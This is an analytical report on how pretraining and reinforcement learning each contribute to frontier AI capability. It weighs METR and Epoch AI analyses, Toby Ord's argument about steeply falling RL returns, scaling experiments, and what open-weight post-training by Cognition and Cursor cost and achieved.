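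Part of o3's lead over GPT-4o in these comparisons comes from extra computing each time someone uses it, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. But GPT-4o would gain much less from writing at the same length, because it had not had the post-training that makes long reasoning useful. An outsider who wants the benefit of long reasoning has to pay for both the training and the longer answers.

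Two base models with the same loss on OpenAI's code could still differ in other subjects. Extra mid-training on mathematics, for example, might raise o3's scores without changing its loss on code much. The index also favours tasks with answers that can be scored. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so GPT-4.5's better base may have helped more with writing or rare facts than 10 points suggest. Radar Digital also notes that the index scores come from different evaluation settings. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, but this doesn't affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models.

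The figures don't settle the argument about pass@k, since GPT-4o might solve many of o3's problems if it had a thousand attempts at each. But they do show that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3, built on the same base model, scored 149. People who had only GPT-4o couldn't get o3's performance by prompting it. Post-training was a large part of o3's value, whether it created new abilities or drew out ones the base model already had.

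The timing of progress at the two companies supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both speedups, reaching Anthropic a year later. Others credit AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research. The two explanations are hard to separate from timing alone, and both could be true.

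### OpenAI's bases improve faster in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, which fall by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss would fall as much in about two months as it did between the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

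Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732.

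In 2025 a developer with the right post-training could get close to the frontier using a base about as good as GPT-4o's. The latest models combine that post-training with much better bases, so an outsider with a 2024 base is in a worse position than the o3 comparison suggests.

The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The new trend line is based on less than a year of models. OpenAI also has little held-out text for the measurement, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

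OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might also have distorted the older part of the graph. Suppose a passage takes 250 tokens with the old tokenizer and 225 with the new one, and a model using each predicts it equally well. If the old model has a loss of 0.90 per token, the new one has a loss of 1.00, because each of its tokens carries more text. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the graph may understate progress from 2023 to 2024 and exaggerate the change in 2026. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 is safer because all four came after the switch.

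The acceleration may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power it had already built up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found. If it is right, loss won't keep falling at the 2026 rate once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

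Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had kept improving its base models while OpenAI's were flat. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the values in 机器之心's report fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 later that year, they fell by 0.013, which would have taken nearly nine months at the earlier rate. The drop looks much steeper if the unreleased November model, at 0.225, replaces Fable 5.2, but this compares a model released in April, which Anthropic must have trained some time earlier, with one that was still internal in November.

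The most puzzling part is that the faster fall in loss didn't show up as faster progress in ability. METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own capability index. If the base determined everything, both should have sped up sharply. A rough calculation shows the same mismatch:

- From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points.
- From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.143, which at the same rate would add 51 points.
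- Adding the 22 points that separated o3 from GPT-4o gives a predicted score of 200.
- GPT-6.2 Astra actually scored 176.4, although it probably had more reinforcement learning than o3.

Later reductions in loss may add fewer points to the index, or points may be harder to gain near the top. A better base model may also supply some of what reinforcement learning used to add, so the two gains overlap.

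METR staff published a different hypothesis on 5 December, in a research note that received less review than METR's reports. They suggested that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, separately from how well they predict the next token. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, as loss did at OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3. When the base models improved quickly in 2026, gains in using tokens may have slowed, leaving the overall rate of improvement about the same. This hypothesis fits the figures, but other explanations would too, because OpenAI hasn't published a separate measure of how well its models use tokens.

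### Experiments that vary both stages

Comparisons between released models can't hold everything else constant, because developers change the data, size, post-training and test settings from one model to the next. In studies such as Yue's, which start from someone else's base model, the researchers usually don't know exactly what was in the pretraining data, which may already have included worked solutions.

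Qi and colleagues avoided this by training more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters. Each went through up to four stages: pretraining on educational web pages, further pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on worked problems, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table compares two models that were each trained on 160 billion tokens of web pages and then another 50 billion tokens, most of them mathematical. It gives their scores on school and competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning.

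| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Pass@16, before | Pass@16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.8% | 17.5% | 34.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 22.0% | 27.8% | 47.6% | 58.4% |

The larger base model raised scores more than reinforcement learning did here, so the small model still scored lower after reinforcement learning than the larger one did without it. The two gains were close to additive, since reinforcement learning raised each model's single-attempt score by about 5 or 6 points.

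Reinforcement learning gave half as large a gain as quadrupling the model's size, but it used far less compute. By the formula used earlier, pretraining the larger model took about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP more than pretraining the smaller one. If reinforcement learning took eight passes over 100,000 problems, with one 1,000-token answer per problem in each pass, it used about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the small model, or roughly a six-hundredth of that extra compute. It would still have used much less if the assumed number and length of answers were off by a factor of ten.

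A larger model isn't always a better base. With equal pretraining compute, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens of web pages reached 20.1% after all the training stages, while a 4-billion-parameter model reached 15.7% because its 80 billion tokens were too few.

The right material in pretraining mattered even more. Adding the extra mathematical text raised the share of problems the small model solved in a school mathematics test after fine-tuning from 6% to as much as 21%. Reinforcement learning also worked better on models pretrained on more mathematics, and without any of the extra text it sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone. This supports the view that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model has already learned. A developer choosing a free base model should therefore consider its training data as well as its loss or size.

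The pass@16 results partly support both sides of the dispute. In the table, reinforcement learning raised pass@16 by more than 10 points, so the trained models solved problems that their fine-tuned starting points had missed in 16 attempts. But when Qi and colleagues trained for more than four passes over the same problems, pass@16 fell sharply, even as the share of correct answers on solvable problems kept rising. They interpret this as sharpening, much as Yue and colleagues do. *ProRL* used far more varied problems, which may be one reason its longer training had a better result.

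Researchers can use small models like these to show that one stage affects another, because they can change one thing at a time and repeat the run. But small models are a poor guide to how large those effects are in frontier models. The 4-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 1/20,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as the limit for most of its 2026 models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training data and model designs of different years, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs only 3.7 times. They describe how results from runs this small can mislead. A small model has little capacity, so careful selection of its data probably helps it more than it would help a large one. Much of the work on model design was also meant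 to prevent failures that happen only in very large runs.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model sometimes gets right, and small models almost never succeed at the tasks that now take up most of the effort at leading companies. A model that solves a fifth of school mathematics problems can practise on such problems. If the same model tried to fix bugs in a large program over 249 turns, it would fail nearly every attempt, and reinforcement learning would look useless for that task even though a stronger base model could improve at it.

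## How much does additional reinforcement learning compute buy?

Companies' early spending on reasoning training produced large gains for little money. Each later gain of similar size has needed several times more compute than the last. Companies could afford such increases only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost. A newcomer's cost of catching up depends heavily on how fast these returns fall, which researchers disagree about.

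### Why the early gains were cheap

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1, on its high setting, with GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77%. On difficult high-school competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

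Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts a number on this gain, in three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's ordinary models.
2. Find the amount of pretraining at which the curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

GPT-4o would have needed an estimated nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on GPQA. Similar comparisons on other tests, and between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, give central estimates of about 10 times, though the Claude estimates range from 1 to 100. The curves behind these estimates are based on few models, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed no improvement from reasoning.

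Some of the gain comes from longer thinking. For the two Claude models, Epoch AI attributes about half the gain to longer thinking and half to training. That may overstate training's share, since 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases its explanation on the same arithmetic. In its illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training a base model that cost only $20 million. Epoch AI also thinks that tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In the original example, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining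 would cost an extra $400 million.

Reinforcement learning also improved DeepSeek's R1-Zero at low cost. Epoch AI notes that the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% in 8,000 training steps. By DeepSeek's published figures, those steps took at most about 78,000 GPU-hours, or less than $160,000.

### Toby Ord's argument that returns fall steeply

In November 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that these low-cost gains were nearly over. His main evidence is two charts from o1's launch, which show its AIME score rising with reinforcement learning compute and with inference compute per question. Both charts have logarithmic horizontal axes that cover a 100-fold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the axes at first, but Ord found a later version that includes them.

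Using 100 times more inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore adds roughly 30 percentage points for inference and 16 for reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take almost four tenfold increases, which Ord rounds to a 10,000-fold increase.

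A chart from o3's launch shows a similar slope. The AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning across o1 and o3. Ord also observes that o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matches it with about a third as many tokens. This fits his rule that ten times the training is worth about three times the inference. He finds the same threefold reduction in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker support, because he used the rule to infer GPT-5's extra training.

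Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, so by Ord's rule it would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He estimates that the industry had already increased reinforcement learning compute a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it had started with almost none. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expected a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

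A possible reason for the poor returns is how little a model learns from each attempt. In an essay published as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares the two stages by the information they supply. Late in pretraining, each token of text still gives the model about 3 bits it could not have predicted. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, a whole attempt gives at most

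information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of success. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. At 2% it is 0.14 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits. A model that writes a million tokens before it gets a score therefore receives at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pretraining.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any given task, while knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful. Developers can also provide more information by giving partial credit or using a teacher model that grades every token. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they practise but improves fewer other abilities than pretraining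 did.

The slope becomes shallower if training gets less informative as it goes on, which happens when attempts get longer. For example, if the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Low information per token does not explain the shallow slope by itself, because if reinforcement learning were always a million times less informative, its curve would start further to the right on a logarithmic chart but could be just as steep.

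### Objections to the 10,000-fold figure

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but doubts the number, because it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, all for one kind of mathematics test, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. The labelled chart supplies the axis numbers that Epoch AI said were missing, but its other objections still stand.

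A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI points to published curves on which performance climbs more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with GRPO. If OpenAI doubled its slope too, reinforcement learning would be about as effective as inference. Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to 100-fold, and the millionfold increase he equates with a GPT generation would shrink to about 1,000-fold. The curves show how sensitive his result is to the slope, but they come from much smaller runs than o1's or o3's, so they don't give a corrected estimate. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

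Epoch AI's other objection is to Ord's expectation that the cost of inference will become a lasting burden. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Each token was more expensive in December, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

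Ord's exchange rate also applies only to tasks that a model can already do by thinking longer. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some long software tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute. Ord's figure is a reasonable summary of how o1 and o3 improved at competition mathematics, but a poor guide to the returns on training agents.

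### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's charts show the results of one company's methods. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared many methods directly, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. They fitted the results with

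score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems. For their best recipe, in one set of comparisons, B was about 2. With that value, the gain builds up like this:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
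|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% |
| One third | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A 50,000-GPU-hour run on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout also followed its predicted curve. A team can therefore test a method on a fairly short run and abandon it if its predicted ceiling is too low. This is useful because some methods that look better early on end up worse.

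The experiments also separate choices that raise the ceiling from those that mostly change how quickly a model approaches it.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Newer formulas for turning scores into updates | Raised substantially | Also somewhat faster |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Raised | Slower at first |
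| More problems in each batch | Raised | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Raised substantially | Scout passed the small model's score with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating and training at the same time, with less waiting | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling scores | Little change | Some change |

The first two rows are less certain than they look. When Khatri and colleagues removed ingredients one at a time from the finished recipe, the speed changed more than the ceiling, which barely moved. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.02, so small differences in the ceiling mean little. Apparently, an ingredient that greatly improves a weak recipe can add almost nothing to a strong one.

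MiniMax had already published the final recipe's precision fix and update formula in its report on M1. A newcomer can read about these for free, whereas a larger model or longer attempts require more compute every time.

Even this study is small compared with what leading companies do. Scout's 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning equal 1% of the GPU-hours Meta used to pretrain it, although the study's GB200s are faster than Meta's H100s. The largest run also reused the same roughly 50,000 mathematics problems many times, so its ceiling may partly reflect a shortage of new problems.

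### What later experiments found

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts between more problems at once, more attempts at each problem, and more training steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, far beyond the usual 8 or 16, and then levelled off. In one set of runs, 512 attempts were best, and 2,048 brought no further gain. Extra attempts made success more reliable on easy problems and found rare solutions to hard ones. One would expect the levelling off when a developer keeps adding compute to the same base model and the same problems.

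*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley, suggests that it is hard to tell in advance when the gains will level off. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like Ord's, and a curve with a ceiling, like Khatri's. The two were often nearly identical over that range. When the researchers continued to 350 steps, almost doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened. Predictions held up well for mathematics and much less well for coding and planning tests.

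Ord assumes that his straight lines are the middle of a longer S-shaped curve, so he and Khatri may agree about the shape and disagree only about where a given model is on it. Published results don't show how close the leading companies are to a ceiling on agent tasks, which now take much of their effort.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They used chess because games are plentiful and a program can check every move. Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and each trained on human games, then on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. They summarise the results as

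score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C ÷ C_ref)

where C is reinforcement learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term says that a base with lower loss ends up with a higher score after the same reinforcement learning. The second says how much each further tenfold increase adds, and this was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern.

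The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These budgets went up to 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the limit for most Claude models, so the percentages are weak evidence of the right split at the frontier. For a newcomer, the more useful finding is that the same reinforcement learning is more effective on a stronger base model.

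### Epoch AI's forecast, a year and a half later

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing about tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs by 2026. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

The forecast estimated the starting point at roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on R1, and the largest runs at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Closing that gap at the assumed rate takes 7 to 11 months, so parity would have come between December 2025 and April 2026. R1's published settings imply a starting point nearer 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would have delayed parity to between March and September 2026.

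This apparently happened much sooner at xAI. Ord reads a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 as showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI puts the model's training cost at around $500 million, so this was a very large run. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining its base model. This is a less direct case, because exceeding the pretraining compute of one base model is easier than matching the largest training runs in the industry.

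The forecast looks less accurate for Anthropic's individual models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so their reinforcement learning can't have reached the level Epoch AI gave for the largest runs in 2025. Post-training has probably overtaken pretraining across whole companies, but the company totals include experiments, which the forecast did not count. Epoch AI was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing at xAI. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can say whether it was right about their largest models.

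The expected slowdown is also hard to check. METR found no break in the overall trend in ability during 2026, but OpenAI's base models were improving much faster in the same period, which could have made up for weaker returns to reinforcement learning.

### The price of catching up

Developers behind the frontier can still get the early gains from reinforcement learning for little money. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 and o1 after 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or about $280,000 at $2 an hour. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used so little reinforcement learning that the compute would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. But both models had first been trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so these amounts don't measure the cost of developing the same ability independently.

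Additional reinforcement learning quickly gets expensive. The table starts from what DeepSeek spent on R1 and R1-Zero and applies Ord's rule that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute lets a model get the same result with about a third as many tokens.

| Reinforcement learning | Relative to V3's pretraining | Tokens needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | 5% | 100% |
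| $2.9 million | 53% | 32% |
| $29 million | 5.3 times | 10% |
| $294 million | 53 times | 3% |

A follower one row behind the leader can sometimes make up the difference by letting its model think three times as long. Moving from the first row to the second costs an extra $2.6 million and cuts the inference bill by about two thirds, so it saves money only if that bill would otherwise exceed about $3.9 million. For the move from the second row to the third, the threshold is about $39 million. A company with few customers may do better to stop training early and pay for longer thinking, while Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to keep training because their inference bills are enormous.

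Catching up is cheaper when the leader is near a ceiling. On Khatri's curve with B at 2, a leader that uses ten times C_mid gets 99% of the possible gain, while a follower that uses 30% of that compute gets 90%. The leader can restore its advantage by raising the ceiling with a larger model, longer attempts or new tasks, but the follower then has to pay for those as well.

Longer thinking helps least on long agent tasks where a weaker model almost never succeeds, and training on those tasks is expensive from the start. In the earlier example, ten million attempts of a million tokens each cost $9.5 million on a base the size of V3, already 1.8 times the cost of pretraining. If a leader had done ten times as much of this training, a follower using the same methods would need $95 million to match it, even if it got the base model for free.

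## How close to the frontier has post-training on open weights come?

Companies that post-train other developers' open-weight models have come within a few points of the best closed models on some coding tests, but on at least one harder test their models score less than half as high. The strongest of these results came from further training a model that had already had a lot of post-training. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, has said the most about its compute. Its further training took several times as much compute as the open model's original training.

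The direct test of whether free weights are enough to approach the frontier is how well a developer does when it downloads another's weights and pays only for further training. Most well-known open-weight models don't provide this test because their developers paid for pretraining as well as post-training. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon pretrain the models they publish, as Marin did on a smaller scale with Snowball.

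Outside developers rarely start from a model that has only been pretrained. Those who download Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, also get what it learned from reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes. Their finished model therefore has to be compared with the one they downloaded, as well as with the frontier, to show what their own post-training achieved.

### The cheap reproductions of early 2025

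Around the time of R1's release, several university groups announced reasoning models that had cost little to train. Berkeley's Sky-T1 cost about $450 and Stanford's s1 less than $50. Both groups fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that could already follow instructions. Berkeley used about 17,000 examples with solutions written by another Alibaba model, and Stanford used 1,000 with solutions from Google's Gemini. The s1 training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours.

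The results were real, but they came from narrow tests. s1's best-known win over OpenAI's o1-preview was in competition mathematics, on a set of 30 AIME problems, where its lead of 12 percentage points amounts to about four problems. The $50 also covers only the cost of copying Gemini's way of reasoning, not the more expensive work of developing that stronger model. Another Berkeley project, TinyZero, trained a small model for about $30 using reinforcement learning without a teacher model, but the small model learned little beyond arithmetic puzzles.

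### SWE-2, trained from Kimi K3

Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin, released a far more ambitious model, SWE-2, in September 2026. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company post-trained it from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The table compares SWE-2 with its predecessor SWE-1.7, K3 and two closed models.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
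|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. It has 100 tasks, so SWE-2's deficit of 0.9 points to Fable 5.1 is less than one task, too small to rank the two models. SWE-2 scored higher than both closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, but less than half as much as either of them on Terminal-Bench 4.

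Cognition's training raised K3's score by 4.5 to 5.8 points on every test, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over K3 varied from test to test. The training closed 80% of that gap on DeepSWE and 64% on FrontierCode, but only 16% on Terminal-Bench 4. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a poor measure of the remaining gap because every model in the table scores above 80% on it. On Terminal-Bench 4, which leaves much more room for improvement, the two closed models are about 30 points ahead of every model trained from open weights.

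The reason is less clear, because the scores fit two explanations. Cognition may have had too few training tasks of that kind. Or K3 may lack something the closed models have, such as a better base or more reinforcement learning on long tasks, which Cognition's own training couldn't supply.

K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for agentic coding, so SWE-2 is a poor test of what an outsider can do with a bare base model, but a better one of how much a second company can add to a finished model. Nearly six points on FrontierCode is an impressive addition.

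Moonshot's contribution looks larger when one compares SWE-2 with SWE-1.7, which Cognition trained from a model about a third the size. K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all four tests even before Cognition trained it further. The switch to K3 accounts for most of the improvement from SWE-1.7 to SWE-2 on three of the tests, including 31 of the 35 points on DeepSWE and 14 of the 20 on Terminal-Bench 4. On FrontierCode, it accounts for about 2 of the 8 points.

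That is good for Cognition's customers but awkward for any business that builds on open weights. A new open-weight release can outperform a model that an outsider has spent months specialising. The outsider can reuse its tasks and software, but it has to pay to repeat the reinforcement learning on the new model, which may be much larger.

#### What Cognition added

Cognition tripled its number of environments and used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in the programs that score the tasks. It also trained the model to use less compute. K3 and SWE-2 both offer several effort levels, which trade quality against cost. Moonshot had trained separate specialists for each subject and effort level, then combined them by distillation. Cognition trained all the levels in one run, with the reward

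R = S − λₑ × C

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, C is the attempt's cost, and λₑ is the penalty at effort level e. Cognition set each penalty to match the slope of K3's own curve of performance against cost. Suppose that, at some effort level, spending another dollar per task raises K3's success rate by two percentage points. The penalty there is then 0.02 per dollar. Spending slightly more or less along the old curve leaves the expected reward almost unchanged, so the model earns more only by getting better results for the same money or the same results for less.

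It seems to have worked. SWE-2 costs 64% less to run on FrontierCode than Fable 5.1, and at medium effort it beats SWE-1.7 with 58% fewer turns. The comparison with closed models like Fable 5.1 partly reflects their developers' profit margins, though, because outsiders can see only the price, not what the models cost to run.

Cognition's summary of the training doesn't include GPU-hours or dollar costs. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so under the assumptions used earlier, a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 135,000 GPU-hours, or $270,000 at $2 an hour. Ten million attempts would cost $2.7 million. These figures illustrate the range and are not estimates of what Cognition spent.

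K3's size adds to the cost of post-training it. Stored at four bits per parameter, one copy takes 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone fill the memory of 18 H100s. Training needs much more memory than that, so few of the people who can legally download K3 can train it.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor provides better evidence about cost, because it has compared its own compute with that of the models it started from. It used to disclose less. When the first Composer model came out, the blogger Simon Willison noticed that a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether it was built on an open-weight model. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 in March 2026 also didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. One of Cursor's founders later called the omission a miss.

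Cursor trained Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, from the same checkpoint of Moonshot's K2.5. Only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base, according to a post by Cursor's Lee Robinson that Dataconomy reproduces. For Composer 2.5, *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts Cursor's own share at 85%. Cursor's *Composer* page divides the remaining 15% between K2 and K2.5, so the total includes both rounds of Moonshot's training.

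Composer 1.5, whose post-training took more compute than its base model's pretraining, fits the same pattern. Cursor, quoted by Digital Applied, says it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. If reinforcement learning made up nearly all of the post-training, Composer 1's post-training took at least about 5% as much compute as the base model's pretraining, close to R1's ratio.

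| Model | Starting point | Cursor's compute ÷ the starting model's |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Undisclosed | At least about 0.05 (inferred) |
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | Over 1 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | About 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | About 5.7 |

The last two rows include continued pretraining, which this report counts as pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage as next-token training on a mixture dominated by code, first on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 256,000, followed by a short round of fine-tuning. Cursor's percentages show that it used several times as much compute as the company whose weights it downloaded, but they combine this stage with reinforcement learning, so they don't prove that post-training alone took more compute than K2.5's pretraining.

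Converting the ratios to dollars requires a guess at how much compute K2.5's training took. If Moonshot trained its 32 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V4, training would have taken 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's addition for Composer 2.5 would then be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $53 million if all of it ran as efficiently as V3's pretraining, and about twice that if all of it was reinforcement learning. The lower figure also applies if Cursor's 85% is a share of GPU-hours instead of FLOP. Newer chips would lower the cost, and Cursor used Nvidia's B300s for the continued pretraining of Composer 2.

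On these assumptions, Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, more than a third of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gives as the limit for most of its 2026 models. Cursor got K2.5's pretraining for free, but that was only about 15% of the total. The rest cost far more than the $294,000 spent on R1's post-training.

#### What the extra compute bought

On Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, a gain of 25.3 points. That put Composer 2 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 58.2%, and behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 63.9%. The tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer than in those tests.

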